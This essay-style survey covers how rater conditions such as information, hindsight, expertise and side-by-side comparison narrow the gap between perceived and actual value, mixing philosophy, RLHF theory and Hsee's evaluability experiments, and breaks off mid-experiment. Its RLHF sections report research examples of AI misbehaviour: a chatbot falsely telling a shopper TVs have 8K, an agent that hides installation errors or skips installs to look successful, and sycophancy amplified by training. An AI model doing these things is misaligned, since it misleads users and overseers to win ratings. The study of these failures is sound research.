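# Evaluator conditions that narrow the gap between perceived and actual value

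## Perceived value, actual value and the conditions under test

People who rate an answer, a product or a piece of advice record how good it looks to them, which may differ from how good it is. The difference matters when someone acts on the ratings, as when a shop sorts its listings by stars or a company trains a chatbot on its users' approval. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tried to reduce the difference by changing the rater's situation in various ways.

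*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how chatbots learn from customers' ratings, describes an imaginary shopper who wants a television that must have 8K resolution (four times as many pixels as the more common 4K). The shop offers three sets, and only the chatbot can see their specifications, so the shopper has to ask. The chatbot replies that options A and C both have 8K, but neither does. Pleased with so clear an answer, the shopper might give the chatbot five stars, buy option A and find out at home that it lacks 8K.

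The five stars record the perceived value of the advice, which is how good it seems to the person rating it. Its actual value is how good it is by a stated measure that does not depend on that rating. Liang and colleagues calculate actual value with a simple formula. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one whose purchase fails the requirement scores −1. A purchase that meets the requirement scores the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest costs $1,438 scores about 0.77. They rescale the stars to run from −1 to 1 so that they can compare the two values. The shopper with the wrong television has a perceived value of 1 and an actual value of −1, the widest gap possible. If the chatbot had truthfully said that none of the sets has 8K, the same shopper would have bought nothing and scored 0, and would quite possibly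 have had a lower opinion of the chatbot.

Even a careful shopper could have given the advice five stars. This was an immediate rating, given at the end of the interaction, before the shopper had seen any consequences. Liang and colleagues observe that rating advice at that point means predicting how useful it will turn out to be. The shopper based that prediction on the chatbot's reply, which was also what the shopper was rating.

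### Three yardsticks

A known right answer, such as the specification table, is the cleanest measure because it is exact and the same for everybody, but it leaves out whatever nobody wrote into it. The formula above counts only one requirement and the price, so a shopper who never notices the missing pixels and loves the sound still scores −1. Tables can also be incomplete. In another of Liang and colleagues' dialogues, the table lists the cheapest set's resolution as "not specified", yet the chatbot recommends it as an 8K set. The table doesn't support that claim, but it can't show that the claim is false either. Many questions that people ask advisers also have no known right answer.

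Measuring value by a later outcome captures effects that nobody thought to list. But luck can make sound advice end badly or foolish advice turn out well, and some consequences arrive after the researcher has stopped looking. The outcome also doesn't show what would have happened under a different choice. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a shopper needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot presents the $950 one as the only choice. The shopper buys it and the racks adjust, so the outcome doesn't reveal that a machine with the same feature was available for $180 less.

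When there is no answer key and the outcome would take years, researchers rely on the judgement of someone who knows more than the rater, such as a physician who reads the medical advice or a programmer who reads the code. They hope this extra knowledge is enough, but experts make mistakes too. When experts and raters err in the same direction, the gap between perceived and actual value looks small even though both are wrong. The comparison can also be circular when the raters are experts themselves, because they will do well against a standard of expert opinion almost regardless of the truth.

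### Bias and noise

Ratings can contain both noise, which is scatter, and bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Collecting more ratings and averaging them removes the noise but leaves the bias. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate bias with a team of friends at a shooting arcade whose shots all land off target in much the same place, so that anyone would bet on the next shot landing there too.

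Suppose an answer's actual value is 5 on a ten-point scale, and five raters give it 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Their average is 7, so the bias is 2. The ratings differ from that average by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and the mean of the squares of these differences is also 2. They differ from the actual value by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the mean of those squares is 6, which is the squared bias of 4 plus the 2 from the scatter. Mean squared error always equals bias squared plus noise squared, where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this rule trivial and extremely important in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. If a thousand independent raters of the same kind replaced the five, the noise in their average would almost vanish, but the squared bias of 4 would remain.

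Kahneman also tells Nesterak that an organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving several people the same case and looking at how much their judgements vary. Detecting bias requires a correct answer to compare against, because raters who agree closely may share the same mistake.

Averaging also helps less when raters resemble one another. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give an example with a thousand raters in groups of 200, where each group shares the same working conditions. If the correlation between ratings within a group is only 0.1, the thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured that correlation among people who rate chatbots, but the calculation is standard in survey statistics.

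A bias harms a comparison when it favours one option over another. Suppose television A is worth 6 and television B is worth 4. If raters overrate both by two points, they record 8 and 6, and A still comes first. If they overrate only B, by three points, they record 6 and 7, and B comes first. If they overrate only B, by one point, A still leads 6 to 5, but its lead is halved, so ordinary noise puts B first more often.

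A bias that affects all options equally does not change their ranking, but it can still mislead someone who could choose none of them. A shopper who overrates every item in a shop by the same amount will pick the best one, but may have been better off buying nothing. A change that lowers every rating by two points may close the gap between perceived and actual value without changing any choice between the options.

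### From ratings to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, engineers take a raw language model, which only continues text, and train it to answer questions. Second, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new output and expresses the prediction as a single number. Third, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. None of these steps requires anyone to check an answer against the specification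 table, although a rater may happen to do so.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict the share of people who will prefer one to the other. Equal scores predict an even split. If a share p prefers the first answer, the difference is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Because only the difference matters, adding a constant to every answer's score changes nothing, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, so raters who are equally generous to all answers don't affect the result. Their paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong. The comparisons that matter for sycophancy are between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If raters lean towards agreement in these comparisons, the reward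 model can learn to score agreement higher.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters who work under strain may come to prefer more soothing answers, and they use illustrative figures to show how training could amplify a small preference. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters would normally split evenly between them, but a fifth of the ratings come from strained people whose preference for the soothing answer is 15 percentage points higher. The soothing answer's overall share rises from 50% to 53%, and the reward model scores it about 0.12 higher than the other. Training then multiplies the odds of the soothing answer against the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 1, the factor is 1.13, which is hardly noticeable. If λ is 0.1, the factor is about 3.3, and a model that used to give the two answers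 equally often now gives the soothing one 77% of the time. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not remove the three-point shift, because it is bias rather than random error.

The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approaches, and it magnifies justified differences in reward as much as unjustified ones. Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation enlarges a bias already in the reward rather than creating one. They also show that the effect depends on the starting model. Optimisation can shift the model's behaviour a lot if it starts out agreeing with a false belief about as often as correcting it, but very little, at least under moderate pressure, if it agrees only once in a hundred times.

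A simple count of wins also doesn't settle which kind of answer the reward favours on average. For example, 60% of raters might prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten pairs, while only 1% prefer it in the tenth, perhaps because the agreement is absurd. The agreeing answers win nine of the ten pairs, but on the reward model's logarithmic scale the one large loss outweighs the nine small wins, so the average reward slightly favours correction.

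Optimising hard for a learned score carries some risk even when the ratings are unbiased. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and Lambert regards over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, as unavoidable with this kind of reward. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It still learns from the raters' choices, and it is also prone to over-optimisation.

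RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly replace human raters with programs that check outputs, for instance by comparing them with a known answer or running a test. The conditions under which people rate outputs matter for the remaining tasks, where a correct answer is hard to define or check.

### The six conditions

The changes to the rater's situation that researchers have tried fall under six headings, each with its own target.

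- More information. An informed rater has facts, sources, tools or criticism that an ordinary rater lacks, which should remove errors of plain ignorance, like that of a shopper who cannot see the table.
- A later rating. Time, or news of the outcome, should weaken the hold of a first impression and of the adviser's own promises.
- A rating after real use. Living with an option replaces a forecast of what it will be like with experience of it.
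- Options side by side. In joint presentation the rater sees the options together, and in separate presentation one at a time. Putting them together should help with features that are hard to judge without something to compare them with.
- Expert raters. Training and practice should catch mistakes that a lay person has no means of noticing.
- Raters from among the people affected. An affected party bears the consequences of what is being rated, and should be less likely to overlook a harm or a need that means little to an outsider.

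Three kinds of rating that come after the immediate one are often confused, and the television example shows how they differ. A delayed rating is one given later, whether or not the rater has learned anything new. The shopper gives one by rating the chatbot again the next morning, before the set arrives, with no new information. A hindsight rating follows news of an outcome, real or simulated, and can come soon after the immediate rating. In their experiment with human shoppers, Liang and colleagues collect an immediate rating, tell buyers whether the item meets their requirement and ask for a second rating, all within a session of about five minutes. A follow-up rating comes from the same person after acting on the advice or living with the option, for instance after three months of watching the television.

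Raters can have different amounts of hindsight. With what Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, the rater gets limited information about the outcome, much as a buyer learns about the television they bought but little about those left in the shop. Oracle hindsight gives the rater full information, which would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher. When the outcome is simulated, the value of hindsight depends on the quality of the simulation.

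A follow-up rating after three months can reflect several changes. Time has passed, the shopper has learned the resolution, and they have also got used to the picture or become reluctant to admit to a bad buy. If the rating drops from five stars to two, a researcher cannot tell from the drop alone which of these was responsible. Finding out would require comparison groups of shoppers who wait without learning anything and shoppers who learn the resolution at once but never take the set home.

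## Theoretical reasons why a better-placed judge might judge better

Philosophers have long tried to describe the person whose judgement deserves more weight, and their descriptions touch on all six conditions. They disagree over whether such a judge discovers what is valuable or determines it, which affects what a researcher can measure judgements against. More recently, computer scientists have used equations to show how errors arise when raters see too little of what happened or rate before the consequences arrive, and how those errors affect the behaviour of a trained system.

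### Hume's true judge

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that some judges of taste are better than others, despite the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. He grants that beauty lies in the feeling of the person who contemplates an object, not in the object itself, but he thinks that ranking the poet John Ogilby level with Milton is as absurd as calling a molehill as high as a mountain. He uses a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one judge can be better than another. Two men taste a barrel of wine. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other good apart from a slight taste of iron, and people ridicule them both. When someone empties the barrel, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom, which explains both tastes.

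Hume's true judge has good sense, delicacy of taste, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture, improves with practice. A newcomer to an art can say at most that a whole work seems good or bad, while a practised judge can identify the merits and faults of each part. Good sense lets a judge see whether a work serves its purpose, such as persuading in a speech or instructing in a history. All five qualities are reasons to use expert raters.

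Hume observes that even the coarsest painting has some lustre and will delight anyone who has seen nothing better. The comparison he has in mind is long acquaintance with works from different ages and nations. Comparison is also a reason to show raters their options side by side. Seeing two poor paintings together might help a rater tell which is worse, but it would not provide that long acquaintance.

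Hume also gives a reason to prefer a later rating. He wants judges to go through any important work more than once, because a first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" that blurs merits and faults together. He adds that florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon stops pleasing. Waiting a week without rereading the work would not provide the benefit he describes. He also gives some support for informed raters, remarking in passing that many people perceive beauty only faintly on their own but can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out.

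Hume's requirement that critics be free from prejudice counts both for and against affected parties as judges. A critic who reads a speech from another age must imagine being in the original audience, because the orator was addressing that audience and its opinions. Raters drawn from that audience would not need to imagine it. But Hume also tells critics to set aside any friendship or enmity with the author and any interest of their own, and affected parties have an interest by definition.

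Hume holds that the joint verdict of such judges is the true standard of taste. He admits that they are rare and that people may dispute who qualifies. He also allows for differences in which nobody is at fault, since a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. On his account, no single answer is right in such cases, so averaging the ratings of readers at these three ages would wrongly treat their differences as noise.

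### Judges who know the options

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) summarises John Stuart Mill's test for what makes a person's own life go well. If someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving moral considerations aside, that option contributes more to the person's well-being, whatever other properties the two have. This supports rating after real use. But Mill's competent judges must know both of the pleasures they compare, and most follow-up ratings don't meet that requirement, because a buyer who has spent three months with television A has usually not lived with television B.

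In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls described competent judges of disputes between people. They know the relevant facts, reason well and sympathise with the interests at stake. He relied only on their considered judgements, which they reach after carefully inquiring into the facts and giving everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. The judges must not stand to gain personally from the decision or fear punishment for it. These rules favour informed raters who take their time, and they allow affected parties to give evidence but not to make the judgement.

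Another group of philosophers defines a person's good by what that person would want if they knew enough. Sobel gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, so marrying him would not benefit her. People can also fail to want what would benefit them, like someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one taste. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that what is good is what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of attaining it. A specification table provides only some of the intellectual part of that forecast. Living with a television provides some of both parts, but only for that television.

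Richard Brandt developed the idea in a 1979 book. According to *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by Gwern, Brandt measures utility by how far a life satisfies the desires of the person's fully informed self. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what counts is what the informed self would want the actual person to want. The difference matters because information can destroy a desire that was worth having. Someone who knows every scene of a thriller may not want to watch it, but could still recommend it to a friend or to their earlier self.

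These accounts give a strong reason to ask affected parties. If a person's good depends on what that person would want when informed, an outsider who knows every fact about the options can still recommend the wrong one. This only partly conflicts with Hume and Rawls, who want judges without a stake, because a stake isn't always a source of bias. It can bias tenants who rate a plan that moves costs from tenants to landlords, but when shoppers rate advice about their own televisions, their stake is part of what the rating should measure.

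Combining the ratings of several affected people raises another problem, because an average assumes that one person's four stars mean as much as another's. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine an objection they call important, that preference-based theories of well-being cannot make sense of such comparisons between people.

### A standard or better evidence

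The claim that a well-placed judge judges better has two readings. The first is that the judge's verdict sets the standard, so an option is good because the judge favours it. The second is that the option is good or bad regardless of the verdict, and a well-placed judge's verdict is better evidence of which it is. Sobel draws this distinction by asking whether a person's informed desires ground their good or merely track it.

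David Enoch illustrates the point with a watch in *Why Idealize?*, the 2005 article Sobel is answering. People put fresh batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and nobody would need to worry about the batteries. Enoch thinks the same applies to judges. Anyone who improves a judge's conditions appears to believe that there is a correct answer to find, and so is not entitled to treat the verdict as the standard.

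Sobel replies with an example about tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, an experimenter might cleanse the taster's palate between samples, keep the taster's hunger constant and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions make sense even if the experimenter has no idea which flavour should win. They give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and the taster's own liking then determines which is best for them. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false impression is not really a desire for the thing as it is. Enoch was not persuaded and published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

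Loeb (1995) rejects both Brandt's and Railton's informed-desire accounts. He argues that Brandt's fails to adequately capture the intuition that information improves a person's desires. Railton's captures it better, but only by idealising the person so much that it weakens the link between their good and their actual motives, and that link was meant to be a strength of the approach. Loeb recommends giving up full-information accounts altogether.

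If judges' verdicts are evidence of actual value, a researcher can check them against something independent, such as a specification table, and may find that experts were wrong or that extra information made raters worse. If the verdicts instead define actual value, no such check exists, and a study can only measure how far ordinary ratings differ from those given under the preferred conditions. The choice of conditions then partly fixes the result. For example, if a television's actual value is defined as whatever its owner thinks of it after three months, no experiment could show the owner's three-month rating to be mistaken.

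Hume offers support for each side. He calls the joint verdict of true judges the standard, but he also insists that the two wine tasters' palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, though their skill would have been harder to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that his archaic terminology invites conflicting readings. In practice, many ratings combine both kinds of value. Owners can be wrong about whether a television has 8K resolution, but it is hard to see what could overrule an informed owner who likes the picture.

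### Whether one judge can take in every option

Both readings rely on a judge who knows what the options are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no such judge is possible when the options are whole lives. In one of his examples, a judge who has already experienced many kisses cannot experience another the way someone would experience a first kiss.

Gwern's post reconstructs the argument as a choice between two kinds of judge. The first lives each possible life in turn and remembers them all, so each life feels different from how it would feel to someone who lives only that one. The second forgets each life before starting the next, and so experiences each one afresh but never has them all in mind at once, and the verdicts reached at different times may conflict. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further worry that the limitations the theory removes from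 the judge "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", so removing them may change what the judge cares about.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions the common idea that people could evaluate their options if they had enough information about all of them at once. She argues that appreciating different lives requires different outlooks, which no single perspective can combine. If the information changed someone enough to appreciate every option, they might no longer be able to speak for the person they were advising.

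Defenders reply that an adviser need not occupy each point of view. Gwern's survey of the replies includes a 2006 doctoral thesis by Anton Tupa, who argues that knowing the facts about a life can be enough to assess it without adopting its perspective. In a master's thesis from the same year, Stephen Campbell proposes that the judge compare lives in pairs, as people compare ice creams, and produce a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument works only if the judge must never err.

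This last reply is enough for most comparisons between rating conditions, because a better-placed rater only has to err less than an ordinary one. But the objection still applies on a smaller scale, because some knowledge replaces the point of view that the rating was supposed to record. Buyers who have got used to television A cannot judge television B as someone new to both would, and programmers with twenty years' experience may no longer be able to tell whether an explanation would confuse a beginner. Other knowledge, such as the price of a cheaper dishwasher, can be given to a rater without changing anything else.

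### Raters who see part of what happened

People who rate AI systems often can't see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze an AI agent that installs software by typing commands, while the rater reads only a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. An empty log entry may then mean either that the agent never tried to install a package or that it tried, failed and hid the errors.

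In Lang and colleagues' model, each run of the agent has an actual value G, which depends on everything that happened. The rater sees a log of the run, has a belief B about which runs could have produced it, and scores it at the average value of those runs, weighted by how likely they seem. This score is the perceived value, G_obs. The rater chooses between logs by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in perceived value multiplied by β, which measures how consistently the rater picks the log with the higher perceived value. This makes the rater Boltzmann-rational. If each run always produces the same log, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant and trains the agent to maximise it.

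Suppose that skipping an installation is worth 0, a failure that appears in the log is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because somebody will have to track it down. A fairly suspicious rater, who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a skipped installation or a hidden failure, scores it at −3. Hiding a failure therefore raises its perceived value from −5 to −3 but lowers its actual value from −5 to −6. Hiding it would lower the perceived value only if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as a skipped installation.

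Lang and colleagues simulated such a rater, who thought the two possible meanings of an empty log were equally likely. The agent they trained hid its errors, and the rater overrated it by 1.5 points on average, which matches a three-point error in half the runs.

A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. In another simulation, installations usually failed and skipping them was the best choice, but the rater was 90% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. The agent learned to attempt the installation and leave its errors visible, because doing nothing would have looked worse to the rater.

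Lang and colleagues name both kinds of behaviour. They define a run's overestimation error as G_obs − G and its underestimation error as G − G_obs, with negative values set to zero. A trained agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and perceived value are both higher than those of the truly best agent. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and actual value are both lower than the best agent's. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with their adviser describing the past week's work in detail, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

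The effect of trust is clearest when the agent has to install NumPy, a numerical library, and a successful installation normally leaves the log empty. When the simulated rater assigned a 90% chance that an empty log meant success, the agent skipped the installation, which also left the log empty, and the rater overrated it by 4.5 points. When the rater assigned a 10% chance, the agent installed NumPy but printed a long report that the rater would rather not have seen. The best policy in both cases was to install NumPy quietly, but the agent didn't learn to do this from either rater's feedback.

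These are tiny artificial worlds, but Lang and colleagues also prove a general result for logs that depend only on what happened. If the agent that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best agent does not look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because average perceived value equals average actual value plus average overestimation minus average underestimation. The agent that looks best has a higher perceived value but a lower actual value than the truly best agent, so raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the truly best agent.

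In the model, better conditions could help for two reasons. First, more information leaves fewer runs that could have produced the same log. Second, expertise can improve the belief B, since an experienced programmer may know what an empty log usually means. Accurate beliefs can even make up for missing observations. Lang and colleagues discuss an unrealistic case in which a perfect reasoner who knows exactly how the agent behaves gives correct feedback on average without looking at the log.

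Developers could instead leave the raters as they are and correct for their limited view during training. In four simulated cases, training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour three times, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training never found it. The correction requires knowing what each rater believes, but small mistakes about this do little harm when the feedback contains enough information to determine the actual values.

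In the first example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Even infinitely many comparisons cannot reveal the value of each case separately, so a learning algorithm could assign an extremely high value to success with the messages switched off and still fit all the feedback. To tell the two values apart, someone would have to see whether the agent had switched off the messages, which the log doesn't show.

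The model assumes a single rater whose values are fixed and correct, so it cannot represent disagreement about values. Under this assumption, the only reason to prefer affected parties to outsiders is that they may see more or hold better beliefs. The model also leaves out agents that talk to the rater, such as an AI system, mentioned by Lang and colleagues, that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing.

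### Foresight and hindsight value

An AI adviser can change what a rater expects to happen next, as the chatbot that made up 8K televisions did. Liang and colleagues define foresight value as the utility a person expects from what follows the conversation, averaged over that person's own beliefs about the world. Because the AI helped form those beliefs, it can raise foresight value without improving the outcome. Hindsight value is the same average taken over the predictions of a world model, a program that simulates what will happen. Designers can keep the conversation out of the program's input so that nothing the AI told the person affects the simulation's predictions.

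Suppose a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper and one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot convinces the shopper that set A is 90% likely to have 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. Set A actually lacks 8K, so a simulator with access to the specification table would give −1. A poor simulator might assign a 30% chance of 8K regardless of the conversation, giving a hindsight value of −0.4. This value is also wrong, but the chatbot cannot raise it by misleading the shopper.

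The conversation can still legitimately affect the outcome by changing which television the shopper buys, but it must not affect the simulator's prediction of how a given purchase turns out. Liang and colleagues conclude that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions. It could still benefit from existing errors. If the simulator overrates set C, a chatbot that steers shoppers towards set C without lying will still get better ratings than it deserves.

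Some consequences arrive after the rating, however long the wait. Liang and colleagues bound the error that this causes when a rater compares two options. They divide time into steps and give each step a reward between r_min and r_max. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. If the rater sees N later steps, the unseen ones start at step N + 1, and each can change the difference between the options by at most r_max − r_min before discounting. Adding up all the unseen steps gives a maximum error of

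γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

Liang and colleagues classify ordinary RLHF as N = 0. With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the bound is then 0.9/0.1 = 9. The total difference between two options can't exceed 10, so the bound excludes very little. Each further step lowers it by a tenth of its value.

The bound also limits how often a Boltzmann-rational rater will prefer the better option. If that option is truly better by 1 point and β is 1, a rater who saw the whole future would choose it 73% of the time. The last column of the table gives the range of percentages the bound allows for a rater who sees only N later steps.

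| Later steps seen (N) | Maximum error | How often the rater picks the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | almost 0% to almost 100% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 48% to 89% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 72% to 74% |

Even after 20 steps, the bound does not guarantee that the better option wins more often than it loses. How long a rater should wait also depends heavily on γ. At γ = 0.99, where distant consequences matter more, the maximum error after 50 steps is still about 60 out of a possible 100. Reducing it to the same fraction of the possible total as in the table's last row would take more than 500 steps.

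These are worst cases. A shopper may notice a missing feature as soon as they switch on the television, and the actual error then falls almost to zero after one step. But if two investments perform identically for 20 years and one then collapses, the first 20 yearly ratings will contain no sign of the collapse.

The proof also depends on assumptions that real raters may not meet. One is that the rater sees the outcomes that bear on the value of the choice. The buyer of the $950 dishwasher could own it for another 50 steps without learning of the cheaper one, and might still value the purchase at 1 when Liang and colleagues would score it at 0.81.

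The rater must also value the outcomes correctly once they are visible. In the training method Liang and colleagues propose, raters see the earlier conversation as well as the simulated outcome, so a chatbot's charm could still affect the rating even if it didn't affect the outcome. People may also defend a choice because they made it. The formula does not include these errors, and showing the rater more steps may not reduce them.

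Simulated outcomes must be independent of what the AI told the user. Even then, the formula covers only the steps that the rater has not seen and has no term for mistakes in the simulated steps. A longer simulation might add mistakes faster than it removes uncertainty. Liang and colleagues found that chatbots trained on simulated hindsight gave better advice, but their experiments do not measure how the error changes with N.

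The formula also assumes that raters give unseen steps no value. Real raters guess their value, and an adviser can influence those guesses. The maximum error doubles in the worst case, where the rater expects one option to have the largest possible advantage in the unseen steps but the other turns out to have it. With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the maximum error would then be 18 at N = 0 and about 2.2 at N = 20.

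## Experiments on showing options together or one at a time

People often know a fact about an option without knowing whether it is good or bad. A student who reads that a music dictionary has 10,000 entries may not know whether that is a lot, but knows that a torn cover is a fault. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, argues that this explains why people sometimes prefer one option when they see the options separately and another when they see them together. An attribute that is hard to judge alone has little influence on the rating of an option seen alone, but gains weight when people can compare two options. An attribute that is easy to judge alone gains much less from the comparison, so its relative weight falls. If the shift is large enough, the preference reverses.

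### The two dictionaries

Hsee asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a used music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both and said how much they would pay for each. Each of two other groups saw only one of the dictionaries and believed the shop had no other.

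According to Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 if it was A and $20 if it was B, while students who saw both offered $19 for A and $27 for B. Dictionary B went from $4 behind to $8 ahead, and both the shift and the $8 lead were far too large to put down to chance. It is less certain that students who saw only one dictionary valued A more, since a $4 gap would appear about one time in ten even if students valued the two equally.

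If raters ignore an attribute because they don't know its range, telling them the range should have much the same effect as showing them a second option. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Hsee told all the students that less distortion meant better sound, but told only some of them that most players had between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average prices.

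| Range of distortion | Presentation | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Joint | $228 | $204 |
| Unknown | Separate | $212 | $256 |
| Known | Joint | $222 | $186 |
| Known | Separate | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the range was enough to remove the reversal. Students who knew it ranked the players the same way in both presentations.

Hsee and colleagues also tested how ratings change as raters learn more about the scale. They asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw only one applicant, with a score of 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400. Among students who knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for the lowest score to 5.8 for the highest. Among those who knew that the average score was 1,250, ratings depended mainly on whether the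 applicant was above or below it, averaging 4.6 and 4.7 for the two lower scores and 6.4 and 6.8 for the two higher ones. Among those who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the average ratings rose with each score, from 3.0 to 4.0, 6.5 and 8.3.

### When the lesser option wins

The dictionaries involve a trade-off, so a student who prefers the tidier one has made no obvious mistake. In three later experiments reported in *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) removed the trade-off by making one option better on the only attribute that should matter to a buyer.

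In one experiment, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup, which looked overfilled. A second experiment showed 98 students life-size drawings without measurements, and the larger serving exactly filled its cup. In the third, 104 students priced dinnerware at a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, for a total of 31 intact pieces.

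| Goods | Better option alone | Lesser option alone | Better option, joint | Lesser option, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream with measurements | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, life-size drawings | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

In every experiment, students who saw only the lesser option offered more than students who saw only the better one, while students who saw both offered more for the better one. Hsee argues that people who see one serving of ice cream compare it with its cup, while people who see two compare the servings with each other. He adds that students who saw only one option did not knowingly prefer the worse one, because only the experimenter could see that it was worse.

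These experiments let us check whether people ranked the options correctly, but not whether they priced them accurately. A set with 31 intact pieces is better than one with 24, and people ranked the options correctly when they saw them together. Showing the two measured servings together raised the price of the larger by 19 cents and lowered the price of the smaller by 70 cents, but we cannot tell which prices were closer to what the ice cream was worth to the students. The purchases were also hypothetical.

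Hsee expects the effect to be weaker among people who sell ice cream, because they know what 8 ounces is worth without looking at the cup. He did not test this, but it fits the CD player results. A comparison, a stated range and long experience may all help people judge how good a given value is.

Many other reversals have no objective standard even for ranking the options. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White on a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When the settlements were shown together, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when they were shown separately, 71% rated the equal one higher. The comparison drew attention to the extra $100, but fairness between neighbours is a legitimate concern, so the reversal doesn't show which group judged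 better.

### Choosing people by past performance

Hsee's 1996 paper also includes a hiring experiment in which 112 students made salary offers to hypothetical programmers. One programmer had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with high grades. Those who saw both offered $33,200 to the experienced programmer and $31,200 to the other, although that difference was statistically weak. Because the programmers were hypothetical, the experiment could not show which one was worth more.

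In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) compared hiring choices with employees' actual performance. Participants acting as employees did two rounds of a task. Some added sets of five two-digit numbers, which men are stereotypically expected to do better, and others searched for words in a grid of letters, which women are stereotypically expected to do better. The 554 participants acting as employers then saw an employee's gender and first-round score, and chose whether to hire that person or someone drawn at random from the pool. They earned $1 for each correct answer their employee gave in the second round.

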